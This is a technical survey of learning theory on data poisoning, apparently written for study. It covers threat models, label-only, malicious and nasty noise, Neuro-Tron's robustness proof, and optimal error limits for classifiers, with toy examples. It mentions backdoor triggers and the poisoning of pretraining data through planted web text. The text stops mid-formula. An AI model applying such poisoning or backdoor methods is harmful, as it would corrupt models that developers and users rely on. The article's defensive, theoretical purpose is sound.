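# Non-additive corruption of training data: which robustness guarantees survive when inputs as well as labels are altered

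## What an adversary can change in a training set

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm, the learner, infers a rule from examples. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, and y is its label, the output the rule should give for x. The task is classification if the labels are categories and regression if they are numbers on a continuous scale, in which case statisticians often call the label a response. The learner usually looks for the rule with the lowest loss on its training set. The loss is a number that grows with the gap between the rule's outputs and the labels.

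Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a training set. Many mathematical guarantees against it assume additive label distortion, in which the adversary leaves every input unchanged and adds to each label an error no larger than a fixed bound, theta. Non-additive corruption is any other alteration: replacing a label outright, transforming an input, or inserting or deleting examples.

In a toy training set of ten examples, the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the labels are -1 for inputs up to 5 and +1 for the rest. The learner picks the cut on the number line that makes the fewest training mistakes, predicting -1 below the cut and +1 above it. If an adversary changes the labels of 6 and 7 to -1, a cut at 7.5 fits all ten altered examples, so the training error is zero. On fresh, unaltered data in which each number is equally likely, the same cut gets 6 and 7 wrong, so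 its clean test error is 20%. The guarantees concern this clean test error, but the learner can compute only the training error.

Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar (2020), in *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack*, model the adversary as a map from examples to examples. The learner receives only the adversary's version of each clean pair, but is scored by its expected loss on clean pairs. They prove a guarantee for additive label distortion in a small class of neural networks. A map that handles one example at a time cannot drop examples or compare them to choose which ones to alter, so a fully general adversary has to map a whole dataset to a whole dataset. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses this broader approach, defining a threat model as the set of modifications the adversary may make to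 the training data.

Altering inputs after training is a different problem from altering the training set. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "poisoning" for attacks during training and "evasion" for modifying the inputs that a finished model receives. A defence against evasion aims for low loss on the worst permitted version of each test input, whereas a defence against poisoning aims for low loss on ordinary test inputs after learning from bad data. Success at one does not imply success at the other. In a backdoor attack, the adversary alters inputs at both stages, placing a trigger (a pattern or transformation) in training inputs and presenting it again after training to make the model misbehave.

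### Four questions that define a threat model

A threat model must specify what the adversary can alter, how, how much, and with what knowledge.

An adversary may control only the labels. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), every input stays the same and each label either remains y or becomes -y. Vassilev and colleagues also describe adversaries who can modify training examples but don't control their labels. In a clean-label attack, every example in the altered training set still has a correct label. Stronger adversaries control both inputs and labels. An adversary who can't edit any examples may still influence which ones are in the training set.

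An adversary can shift a value by a limited amount (bounded addition) or apply an operation to the original (transformation), such as rotating a picture or paraphrasing a sentence. A transformed example still depends on the original, whereas a replacement can be wholly unrelated to it. The adversary can also insert or delete examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes deletion as selective censoring, in which the learner sees only the data that fall inside an event the adversary chooses.

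**How much.** A budget can limit the size of each change or the number of changed examples, and the two are hard to compare. The adversary in Karmakar and colleagues' model may corrupt every label in the dataset, though none by more than theta. An adversary with a corruption rate eta may alter only that fraction of the examples, but can do as it likes with them. (Alterations can also fall on single coordinates of many inputs, in which case counting damaged examples says little about how much data remains usable.)

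*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2025) uses a single cost function to specify what an adversary can change, how, and how much. The function assigns a cost to turning any example into any other, and the average cost over the dataset must not exceed 1. If every change costs 1/eta, the adversary can replace a fraction eta of the examples. With eta = 0.2, each change costs 5, so in a dataset of ten examples, where the total cost can be at most 10, the adversary can make two changes. Assigning an infinite cost to any change of input protects the inputs. Additive label distortion fits the same scheme if label changes up to theta have zero cost and all other changes have infinite cost.

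Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know the training data, the model's architecture and its settings, black-box attackers know little or nothing about the system, and gray-box attackers fall in between. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* assumes an adversary who knows the model's parameter values at every training step. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers a much less informed attacker, who plants text on the web without knowing which pages a developer will collect. This attacker can run publicly released filtering tools on the text beforehand, but has no access to the developer's data, code or model.

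The adversary's aim determines which error to measure. Someone who wants to degrade a model's overall performance will try to raise its average test error. Someone who wants one particular loan application approved needs only a single wrong prediction, which may barely change the average.

### Any numerical change is an addition

The word "non-additive" needs some care, because arithmetic lets anyone write any change to a number as an addition:

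y' = y + (y' - y).

The same holds for an input stored as a list of numbers, as long as the list keeps its length. So replacing a value breaks a proof only if the proof relied on a property of the added error that the replacement lacks. The three properties that matter most are that the error has a useful bound, is independent of the input, and enters the calculation as a separate term.

If a label y can only be -1 or +1, flipping it adds -2y, an error of size exactly 2. A bound theta on the size of each error therefore rules out every flip when theta is below 2 and allows every flip when theta is at least 2. A useful budget has to limit the number of flipped labels instead. The error also depends on the label it corrupts, since it is -2 for a positive example and +2 for a negative one, and the label in turn depends on the input.

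The error in a corrupted response can depend on the input even if the adversary ignores the inputs. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways of corrupting a regression dataset without looking at the inputs, which are contaminating the noise added to a response and replacing the whole response. Suppose the true response is 3x. If the adversary adds 50 to some responses, the error in each is 50, whatever the value of x. If the adversary instead sets some responses equal to 50, the error is 50 - 3x, which depends on x and is 47 at x = 1 and 20 at x = 10. A proof that allows the added error to depend on the input, and needs no bound on the error's size, can treat a replaced response as one with an added error.

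The separate term is where altered inputs cause trouble. For a model that predicts wx, a common training step moves the weight w in proportion to (y - wx)x. Add an error e to the label and this becomes

(y - wx)x + ex.

The clean step is intact, and next to it stands a disturbance no larger than theta times |x|. Now add an error d to the input instead. The step becomes

(y - wx)x + (y - wx)d - wdx - wd².

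The disturbance now depends on the label, the square of the error d and the current weight w, so it changes during training. To bound the disturbance, the proof must therefore bound w as well as d. This is why even a small, bounded addition to an input counts as non-additive corruption.

Rotating an image shows all three losses. Suppose a three-by-three grid of pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, has a white vertical bar down the middle column. A quarter turn makes the bar horizontal. Written as an addition, the turn subtracts 1 from the top and bottom pixels of the middle column, adds 1 to the left and right pixels of the middle row, and leaves the other five unchanged. A per-pixel bound that allows this must equal 1, the full range from black to white, so it would also allow any other picture on the grid. The error also depends on the image, since its signs reverse if the bar starts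 out horizontal and it is zero if the image is a plus sign. Because the error is part of the input, the model's weights multiply it, just as w multiplied d above. Describing the change as a rotation is much simpler, because the adversary then chooses one angle rather than nine pixel values.

### Label-only, malicious and nasty noise

Learning theory has standard names for adversaries who corrupt a fraction of the examples without any limit on size.

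Under label-only noise, the adversary may change the labels of a fraction eta of the examples but cannot change any inputs. Blanc and Valiant note that the literature calls this agnostic noise when the adversary acts before seeing the sample and nasty classification noise when it acts afterward.

Malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, lets an adversary change inputs as well as labels, but only in randomly selected examples. In the definition given in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the learner's examples arrive one by one, and each is selected independently with probability eta. The adversary replaces a selected example with any input and any label, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. The learner receives the other examples clean. With eta = 0.2 and ten examples, the adversary gets to replace two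 on average, and in about one sample in nine it gets none.

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced nasty noise, in which a stronger adversary inspects the whole clean sample, chooses which examples to corrupt, and replaces their inputs and labels at will. In Blanc and colleagues' definition, the number of corrupted examples follows the same distribution as the number the adversary controls under malicious noise. Blanc and Valiant instead cap it at a fraction eta of the sample. Statisticians call the capped version strong contamination.

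The table shows the toy dataset under each kind of noise, with insertion and deletion for comparison. The last column gives the cuts that make the fewest mistakes on the data the learner receives.

| Corruption | What the adversary does | Inputs labelled -1 | Inputs labelled +1 | Best cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Between 5 and 6, no mistakes |
| Label-only noise | Flips the labels of 6 and 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 8, 9, 10 | Between 7 and 8, no mistakes |
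| Malicious noise | Gets 3 and 9 by coin toss; substitutes 6 and 7, both labelled -1 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6, 7, 8, 10 | Anywhere between 5 and 8, two mistakes |
| Nasty noise | Chooses 6 and 7; substitutes second copies of 1 and 10, correctly labelled | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 8, 9, 10, 10 | Anywhere between 5 and 8, no mistakes |
| Insertion | Adds 6 and 7, both labelled -1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Anywhere between 5 and 8, two mistakes |
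| Deletion | Removes 6 and 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 8, 9, 10 | Anywhere between 5 and 8, no mistakes |

The malicious adversary could not remove the genuine 6 and 7 because the coin flips did not select them. The learner therefore has contradictory evidence about both numbers, as it does after an insertion. The nasty adversary removed the informative examples and left a dataset with only correct labels. It could instead have kept those two inputs and flipped their labels, so a nasty adversary can do anything a label-only adversary can do with the same number of examples.

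In robust statistics, "additive contamination" means inserting whole examples, and "subtractive contamination" means deleting them. Neither term refers to adding a number to a label, so "insertion" and "deletion" are clearer names. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that the adversary in Peter Huber's classic model can only add points, whereas under strong contamination it can modify points, which amounts to adding some and removing others. Blanc and colleagues call malicious noise "additive" in this sense because the adversary adds points to a sample from which clean points have been removed only at random.

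### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

An oblivious adversary chooses its alterations before the sample is drawn, while an adaptive adversary chooses them after seeing the sample. The oblivious adversary's budget, eta, is therefore the fraction of the data distribution's probability mass that it may alter. The learner then draws independent examples from the altered distribution.

In the toy case, an oblivious label-only adversary might decide in advance to label every 6 and 7 as -1. If each number from 1 to 10 is equally likely, this uses a budget of exactly 0.2. Suppose the learner draws 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 8, 9, 10 and 10. The sample contains no 6 or 7, so the oblivious adversary changes nothing. An adaptive adversary with the same budget would see that 6 and 7 are missing and flip the labels of the two 8s. A cut at 8.5 would then fit the training set perfectly but misclassify 6, 7 and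 8 on clean data.

Adaptive adversaries can also coordinate their changes across the sample. Blanc and Valiant give the example of fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and a budget of one half. The adaptive adversary counts the flips and converts the rarer value to the other, so the learner receives all zeros half of the time and all ones the other half. An oblivious adversary could produce all zeros every time or all ones every time, but it cannot produce this even mix of the two because it must commit to a single altered coin whose flips are independent.

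In regression, "oblivious" and "adaptive" usually mean something different. Diakonikolas and colleagues call contamination of the responses oblivious if it is independent of the inputs and adaptive if it may depend on them. Under their adaptive contamination, the distribution of a bad response can depend on that example's own input, but an adversary cannot inspect the whole sample and then choose the most damaging examples to corrupt. A regression guarantee against "adaptive" corruption may therefore cover a much weaker adversary than a classification guarantee described with the same word.

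## Proofs for bounded additive errors in labels, and where they fail for altered inputs

Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar proved an early guarantee for nonlinear models in 2020. In the journal version, *Depth-2 neural networks under a data-poisoning attack*, Karmakar, Mukherjee and Papamarkou (2023) wrote that they knew of no earlier guarantee for regression on poisoned data that went beyond linear functions. Both versions assume additive label distortion.

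### The Neuro-Tron theorem

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, with adjustable numbers called weights. The most common unit, the ReLU, takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs relu(z) = max(0, z). The theorem covers networks of depth 2 that average k such units. All k units share one weight vector w, and each applies it to its own fixed transformation of the input. If each transformation picks out one patch of an image, the result is a small convolutional network. If k is 1 and the transformation does nothing, it is a single ReLU with output relu(w·x), and that case is enough to show how the proof works. (The theorem also allows "leaky" units, which output a small multiple of z when z is negative.)

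The correct labels come from a network in this class with unknown weights v. During training, the learner draws fresh inputs and requests their labels from an oracle, a label source partially controlled by the adversary. For each input x, the oracle adds an error e of size at most theta to the correct label with probability beta(x), and otherwise returns the correct label. When beta is constant, it equals the corruption rate eta, which may be as high as 1.

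The learning algorithm, Neuro-Tron, updates its weights after each example by

new w = w + s (y - relu(w·x)) x,

where s is the step size. Ordinary gradient descent would multiply this step by 1 if w·x is positive and by 0 if it is negative, so it would skip every example on which the unit is currently off. Neuro-Tron drops that factor, which makes the algebra tractable.

The theorem puts three conditions on the inputs. The inputs x and -x must be equally likely, the average of |x|⁴ must be finite (|x| is the length of x), and the inputs must vary in every direction. Let lambda be the average squared size of the input along the direction in which it varies least. Let b be the average of beta(x)|x|, and let c = lambda/b - 1. If c is positive, Neuro-Tron ends within distance epsilon of the true weights with probability at least 1 - delta, for every theta below the level at which

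theta² = epsilon² · delta · c.

So the guaranteed distance is about theta / √(delta · c). It is proportional to the largest label error, so it is zero if there are no label errors.

The proof follows the gap g = w - v from one step to the next. Squaring the updated gap and averaging over the random draw gives

avg |new g|² = |g|² + 2s avg[(relu(v·x) - relu(w·x)) g·x] + 2s avg[e g·x] + s² avg[(y - relu(w·x))² |x|²].

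The term with the difference of two ReLUs is the step that clean data would produce, and it pulls the weights towards v. Because x and -x are equally likely, the ReLUs can be replaced by half their linear parts, and the term becomes -s avg[(g·x)²], which is at most -s · lambda · |g|². The term with e separates out the label error and is at most 2s · theta · b · |g|. The last term has a factor of s², so a small step size keeps it small, as long as |x|⁴ has a finite average.

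To finish, the proof replaces 2 · theta · |g| with theta² + |g|², which is never smaller. The result is

avg |new g|² ≤ (1 - s(lambda - b)) |g|² + s · b · theta² + terms in s².

If lambda exceeds b, that is, if c is positive, the squared gap shrinks until the two effects balance at b · theta² / (lambda - b), which equals theta²/c. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/delta times its average with probability at most delta) turns this average into the stated guarantee.

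How strong the guarantee is depends heavily on dimension. Suppose the n coordinates of each input are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation sigma, and beta is constant. Then

c = (sigma / (√2 · beta)) · Gamma(n/2) / Gamma((n+1)/2) - 1,

where Gamma is the function that extends the factorial to fractions. With sigma = 1 and beta = 0.1, c is about 6.98 for n = 2 and about 0.0025 for n = 100. For a failure probability of 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 1.2 theta in two dimensions and 63 theta in a hundred. At n = 101, c is negative and the theorem no longer applies. The cause is that b grows with the typical length of an input, roughly √n, while lambda stays at 1.

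Learning may still be possible when c is negative. Karmakar and colleagues note that multiplying all inputs by a constant raises the tolerable attack probability by the same factor. The rescaled problem has smaller true weights, so converting back to the original units loses some, but not all, of the gain. In the hundred-dimensional case, doubling the inputs raises c to about 1 and reduces the guaranteed distance for the original weights from 63 theta to 6.3 theta. Most of the guarantee's weakness at n = 100 therefore comes from replacing 2 · theta · |g| with theta² + |g|², a bound that is loose unless |g| is close to theta.

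Some error in the recovered weights, proportional to theta, is unavoidable. Suppose no input is longer than R and the adversary may attack every label. The adversary picks false weights u with R · |u - v| ≤ theta, where v is the true weights, and changes every label from relu(v·x) to relu(u·x). No label changes by more than theta. The data are now identical to clean data from a network with weights u, so any algorithm that recovers the weights from clean data will return u, which can be as far as theta/R from v. The guarantee is nearly optimal in the sense that the best possible error and the proved error both grow in proportion to theta, though the constants can be far apart.

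The 2020 paper ends by calling for proofs against adversaries who distort labels in harder ways or corrupt the inputs as well.

### Counting a moved input as a label error

For small movements of the inputs, a short calculation gets part of the way. In the one-weight example earlier, an error in the input left a disturbance that depended on the learner's current weight. That dependence disappears if the learner's altered input x' counts as the real one and the label takes the blame. The unchanged label is

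y = relu(v·x) = relu(v·x') + e, with e = relu(v·x) - relu(v·x').

A ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the size of e is at most |v| · |x - x'|. If the adversary can move an input by at most r, the altered example is an ordinary example at x' with a label error of at most theta = |v|r. For v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r = 0.1, theta is 0.5. If the adversary also distorts the label, the total label error is at most the sum of the two bounds.

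However, the "clean" step now uses the altered inputs, so these have to meet the theorem's conditions. An adversary can break the conditions with very small changes to the inputs. Suppose the second coordinate of every input is either 0.1 or -0.1. With r = 0.1, the adversary can set it to zero throughout the training set. Lambda is then zero, and the second weight keeps its starting value because every Neuro-Tron update is a multiple of x'. Shifting all the inputs in the same direction breaks the symmetry condition instead. An adversary who watches training and chooses each change to suit the current weights breaks the averaging step, which requires each new input to be independent of those weights.

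The conditions can also still hold after the inputs are altered, and the conversion then gives a sensible answer. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the adversary rotates them all by 10 degrees without changing any labels. Each input moves by r = 0.174. The altered inputs are still spread evenly around the circle, and their labels are exactly those that a rotated copy of v would give. Any learner that recovers the weights from clean data will therefore find the rotated copy, which is 0.174|v| from the truth. This error is exactly |v|r, and a learner can't hope for a smaller one under this kind of attack.

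If an adversary moves every input, beta equals 1. If the altered inputs are still Gaussian with sigma = 1, c is -0.20 for n = 2 and -0.90 for n = 100. It is positive only in one dimension, so without rescaling the theorem gives no guarantee in two or more dimensions. Rescaling helps here too. In two dimensions, multiplying the inputs by 2.5 raises c to 0.99 and bounds the distance by about 7.9|v|r with probability 0.9. This bound is better than guessing zero for all the weights only if r is below about 0.13.

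A companion result avoids most of these conditions by promising less. Karmakar and Mukherjee (2020), in *Provable Training of a ReLU Gate with an Iterative Non-Gradient Algorithm*, analyse GLM-Tron, which uses the whole training set at every step. Their bound needs only inputs of length at most 1 and label errors of at most theta, with no symmetry and no assumption about how the adversary picks the errors. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the learned and the true outputs is below

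epsilon + theta² + 4 · theta · |v|.

With theta = |v|r and r = 0.01, this bound is about 4% of |v|², the largest possible squared output. At r = 0.25 the bound exceeds |v|² and is vacuous. It also applies to error on the training inputs, which here are the altered ones, so a learner could meet it and still do badly on clean inputs that the altered set no longer represents.

If the adversary can replace an input, |x - x'| has no limit, so there is no theta to put into these formulas. Karmakar and Mukherjee's other algorithm also depends on theta, because it trains only on examples whose reported label is above theta. The correct output on those examples must be positive, so the unit is on and the problem reduces to linear regression. With unlimited replacement, a large label can be paired with an input on which the unit is off, and this deduction fails. The step (y - relu(w·x))x also grows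 with the length of x, so a few extreme inputs can dominate training. Statisticians call this leverage, and many defences start by filtering out inputs that lie far from the rest.

### A budget for total movement

Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, directly prove a guarantee for altered inputs in classification with labels -1 and +1. The adversary sees the whole clean sample, has unlimited computing power, and adds a displacement to each input while leaving the labels alone. It does not know the random choices that the learner makes during training. They call this a clean-label attack, but after a large displacement the unchanged label may no longer be correct. The theorem limits the total displacement over the sample, so a single input can still move a long way.

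For linear classifiers the argument passes through the gradient, the direction of each training step. If the weights and inputs are bounded and the loss is smooth, moving an input by some distance changes the gradient by at most a constant times that distance. The bound on the weights is what the one-weight example lacked. Let Z be the sum of these gradient errors over T steps of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which updates the weights from randomly drawn examples. The resulting loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most a constant times

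1/√T + Z/T.

Wang and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With 10,000 steps, a total disturbance of about 100 adds no more error than ordinary sampling does, but a total of 10,000 may make the result useless.

They extend the idea to two-layer ReLU networks of finite width trained by stochastic gradient descent, under stronger assumptions. The clean inputs must all have length 1, and the two classes must be separable with a positive margin in the feature space defined by an infinitely wide network of this kind, which is much larger than the original space. The width must also lie between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is familiar from earlier theory, in which the weights of a wide network stay close to their random starting values, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. The upper limit is unusual,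 since the same theory normally favours wider networks. In experiments on real datasets with poisoned training data, accuracy on clean test data first rose with width and then fell.

This guarantee covers altered inputs, but only if the total movement grows more slowly than the number of examples n. Moving every input by a fixed distance r gives a total movement of nr, which is proportional to n. Replacing a fixed fraction eta of the inputs can also give a total proportional to n, because two inputs of length 1 can be up to 2 apart and the total can reach 2 · eta · n. The theorem therefore covers neither case, since it requires the corruption rate or the size of the movements to shrink as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues state that no learning is possible if the perturbations are unrestricted.

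### Networks that fit every label

Some results limit the number of corrupted labels instead of the size of each error. In *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* (2021), the adversary knows the data and the algorithm and can change a fraction eta of the labels in any way, but cannot change the inputs. The method is designed to find weights at which the gradient on the clean data is small. The paper hypothesizes but does not prove that such weights also predict well on new data.

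*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a bound on prediction error for a learner that picks uniformly at random from all ReLU networks that match all n training labels to within a tolerance tau. The networks have width W, depth D, and weights between -M and M. Nobody could run this procedure at a useful size, but it is informative because it is not biased toward simple solutions, so any success must come from the shape of the network and not from the training method.

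The adversary sees all the inputs, chooses up to m of them, and adds an error of at most theta to each of their labels. The correct labels must come from a function that some smaller network, of width w₀ and depth d₀, matches to within tau/2. The risk is the probability that the chosen network is wrong by more than tau on a fresh input. With high probability it is at most about

C · log(q) · W(w₀D + m)/n.

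C depends only on the numbers of input and output coordinates, and log(q) grows linearly with d₀ and logarithmically with everything else. Since the corruption rate eta is m/n, the corrupted labels add about W · eta to the bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a network of width 50 and eta = 0.01, this is already 0.5, so the bound is informative only when eta is well below 1/W. If eta stays fixed as the dataset grows, the risk does not fall to zero, and the logarithm eventually raises the bound above 1.

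The size of the label errors hardly matters in Madhow and Wang's result, because theta appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the error in the Neuro-Tron theorem is proportional to theta. The results differ because Madhow and Wang's risk measures how often the network is wrong, not by how much. Their classification version lets the adversary replace m labels with any class, provided the smaller network separates the correct classes with a margin, so this kind of proof can still work when labels are replaced outright.

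The proof compares two volumes in the space of weights. One is the volume of bad networks, those with risk above some level t that still fit the training set. Such a network gets all n - m untouched examples right with probability at most (1 - t)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. Because the adversary can choose which m examples to corrupt, the proof multiplies this bound by the number of possible choices. With n = 1,000, m = 10 and t = 0.1, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ choices, but the probability for each is below 10⁻⁴³, so the product is still negligible.

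The other volume covers all networks that fit the training set, and the proof has to show that this volume is not too small. The proof starts from the small network that computes the correct function and attaches a memorization gadget, a group of units that adds a narrow spike at each corrupted example. Each spike is just high enough to reach the false label and is zero at every other training input, so the combined network fits the whole training set. A larger network can contain this combined network in a huge number of ways, because the weights leading out of any spare unit can take any value once that unit is switched off.

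The spikes work only if the inputs are clean. Each spike occupies a short interval of the first input coordinate, and no other training input may fall inside that interval. Madhow and Wang assume that this coordinate has a bounded probability density, so randomly drawn inputs rarely land very close together. For 1,000 inputs, a density of at most 1 and an overall failure probability of 0.1, the proof uses spikes about 5 × 10⁻⁸ wide.

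An adversary who controls inputs can supply two examples with the same input and incompatible labels, such as (x, 0) and (x, 1). A network has only one output at x, and no number is within tau of both 0 and 1 if tau is below 1/2, so no network of any size fits the training set. By convention in Madhow and Wang's definition, the learner then returns the network whose weights are all zero, which outputs 0 for every input regardless of the other examples. The adversary needs to alter only one example, because it can copy the input of a clean example and attach a label that differs from the clean one by more than 2 · tau. The corruption rate is then 1/n, the smallest possible above zero.

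Deleting exact duplicates would not fix this, because the adversary can place the second input a small distance h from the first. The output of a network that fits both labels must then rise by at least 1 - 2 · tau over that distance. Restricting the weights to between -M and M limits how steep the network can be, so no network fits both labels when h is small enough.

The part of the argument about the volume of bad networks uses only the untouched examples, so it still holds if the adversary has replaced the other m inputs. If the replaced inputs stay within the permitted range, stay clear of every other input's interval, and have labels within theta of the correct function, the spikes still fit and the whole proof holds. This guarantee can therefore survive some wholesale replacement of inputs, but it fails when altered inputs collide with others and have conflicting labels. A learner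 that accepted a few examples it did not fit would avoid this failure, but the volume comparison would need a new proof for that learner.

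## The lowest error a classifier can reach when inputs and labels are replaced

Madhow and Wang's learner fails on a contradictory pair of examples because it has to fit every example. Empirical risk minimization instead picks, from a fixed class of functions, one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set, as the learner in the toy dataset did with its cuts. Finding that function can take impractically long. But for labels of -1 and +1, theorists now know the exact lowest worst-case error on clean test data that a learner could reach with unlimited data and computing time under label-only, malicious and nasty noise.

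A counting argument gives an upper limit on the error. Suppose one function in the class, the target, labels every clean input correctly, and the adversary controls a fraction eta of the n examples. The target makes at most eta · n mistakes on the received data, so the function with the fewest mistakes on that data also makes at most eta · n.

Under malicious noise, the (1 - eta)n clean examples are an ordinary random sample. The chosen function gets at most eta · n of them wrong, which is a share of eta/(1 - eta). Under nasty noise, the adversary picks which examples to change, so the clean ones are not a random sample and errors must be counted on the original data. The chosen function may be wrong on eta · n clean examples and on all eta · n originals that the adversary changed, so its error can reach 2 eta. The same count applies to label-only noise.

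Errors on fresh inputs will be close to these figures if the sample is large compared with the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The cuts on the number line have VC dimension 1, because a cut can give any single number either label, but no cut labels 3 as +1 and 7 as -1. With VC dimension d, a sample of order d/epsilon² keeps the extra error below epsilon. A richer class therefore needs more data, but neither the richness of the class nor the amount of data changes the part of the error that comes from eta.

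### Two targets that differ on one input

Bshouty and colleagues proved that 2 eta is also the lowest possible error under nasty noise for a deterministic hypothesis, one that always gives the same input the same label. Their proof uses only two target functions and one input that they label differently.

Let eta be 0.1, and change the toy distribution so that the number 6 has probability 2 eta, or 20%. The target is either the cut at 5.5, which labels 6 as +1, or the cut at 6.5, which labels it -1. The two cuts agree on every other number. In both cases the adversary tosses a fair coin for each 6 in the sample and flips its label on heads. Each example has a 20% chance of being a 6 and then a 50% chance of a flip, so the adversary changes 10% of the data on average, which equals its budget.

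The learner now sees 6 labelled +1 half of the time and -1 the other half, with everything else correct. Both targets produce this same distribution, so the learner can't tell them apart with any amount of data or computation. A deterministic hypothesis assigns one label to 6, which is wrong for one of the two targets and gives a 20% error on that target. Choosing the label by a coin toss at the end of training doesn't help, because for at least one target the learner still has a 20% error at least half of the time.

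This adversary changes only labels, so the limit of 2 eta also holds for label-only noise. Knowing the true distribution of the inputs would not help the learner either, because the adversary leaves it unchanged.

A malicious adversary can't choose which examples to spoil, so it has to outnumber the honest 6s. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved the limit for this case. In a simplified version of their argument, 6 has clean probability p, and the adversary uses every turn it gets to submit a 6 with the wrong label. Correctly labelled 6s then arrive at a rate of (1 - eta)p and wrongly labelled ones at a rate of eta. The two rates match when

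p = eta/(1 - eta),

which is 11.1% for eta = 0.1. The learner again has no way to tell the targets apart, and a deterministic hypothesis risks an error of p. This is far below the 20% for label-only noise. Choosing which examples to hit is worth more to the adversary here than being free to rewrite their inputs.

Random label flips are much milder than adversarial corruption. Kearns and Li note that, given enough data, learners can tolerate any rate of random label flips below one half for finite classes, because the correct label stays in the majority at each input. They also show that a learner using only positive examples of rules that join yes-or-no conditions with "and", over v variables, cannot guarantee with high confidence an error below (v - 1)eta on both positive and negative inputs. With 21 variables and eta = 0.01, this bound is 20%.

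### Hypotheses that toss coins

A randomized hypothesis predicts +1 with a probability that depends on the input. Its error is the probability that its prediction is wrong, averaged over inputs. If it predicts +1 with probability 1/2 on each 6 in the label-only example, its error is 10% for either target, half the limit for deterministic hypotheses. Any other probability would give a higher error for one of the two targets.

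Kearns and Li say their results also hold for hypotheses that toss coins, but their proof of the malicious limit doesn't cover them, since tossing a fair coin on the inputs where their two targets disagree halves the error for both. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, showed that no learner can get an error below half of eta/(1 - eta). They came close to that error only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs, and with a sample proportional to the VC dimension they got the error down only to 6/7 of the deterministic limit. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, closed this gap and also found the best randomized errors for the other two kinds of noise.

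| Corruption | Best deterministic error | At eta = 0.1 | Best randomized error | At eta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only noise | 2 eta | 20% | eta | 10% |
| Malicious noise | eta/(1 - eta) | 11.1% | half of eta/(1 - eta) | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise | 2 eta | 20% | 3 eta/2 | 15% |
| Nasty noise, clean input distribution known | 2 eta | 20% | eta | 10% |

For deterministic hypotheses, an adversary who chooses which examples to corrupt can do no more harm in the worst case by replacing both inputs and labels than by replacing labels alone. For randomized hypotheses, replacing inputs as well raises the lowest achievable error by eta/2, unless the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs.

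The importance of the deterministic column is debatable. Blanc calls the old lower bound unsatisfactory because the adversary may draw labels at random while the learner has to commit to one. The bound also depends on a single input with a large share of the probability. Suppose instead that two targets disagree on 1,000 inputs that share the 20% equally. The learner can build a deterministic hypothesis by tossing a coin once for each of these inputs and recording the result as its label. About half of these labels will be wrong whichever target is the true one, so the error is close to 10%. Blanc adds that in practice a learner could memorize the labels of very common inputs, but that helps only if it can get those labels from somewhere other than the poisoned data.

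All these figures are averages over test inputs, and in the example the randomized hypothesis makes all its mistakes on the number 6. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that the limits are different, and grow with the VC dimension, when an adversary targets one chosen test input.

### Satisfying every possible target at once

Blanc's learner for malicious noise relies on a rule that it can check without knowing which examples are corrupt. For every function c in the class, the hypothesis's expected number of mistakes on the training examples whose labels c matches must be at most half the number of training examples whose labels c contradicts.

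The true target c matches every clean example, so it contradicts at most eta · n examples, all of them corrupt. A hypothesis that obeys the rule therefore makes at most eta · n/2 mistakes on the (1 - eta)n clean examples, so its error rate on them is at most half of eta/(1 - eta), the optimum.

It isn't obvious that any hypothesis can obey the rule for all functions in the class at once. To prove that one does, Blanc writes the rule as a loss. Let h(x) run from -1, for always predicting -1, to 1, for always predicting +1, with 0 for a fair coin. The rule then requires that the average over the training set of

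2c(x)y - h(x)(c(x) + y)

be at most zero. A matching example contributes four times the probability of a mistake, and a contradicting example contributes -2.

This loss is linear in h, so Blanc can apply von Neumann's minimax theorem. In the corresponding game, an opponent names a function c and the learner has to keep the loss at or below zero. If the learner can do this on average against every random mixture of functions announced in advance, then by the theorem a single hypothesis does it against every function.

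Replying to a mixture is easy. If m is the average of c(x) over the mixture, the average loss at an example is 2my - h(x)(m + y). This is at most zero for both possible labels as long as

2m/(1 + m) ≤ h(x) ≤ 2m/(1 - m),

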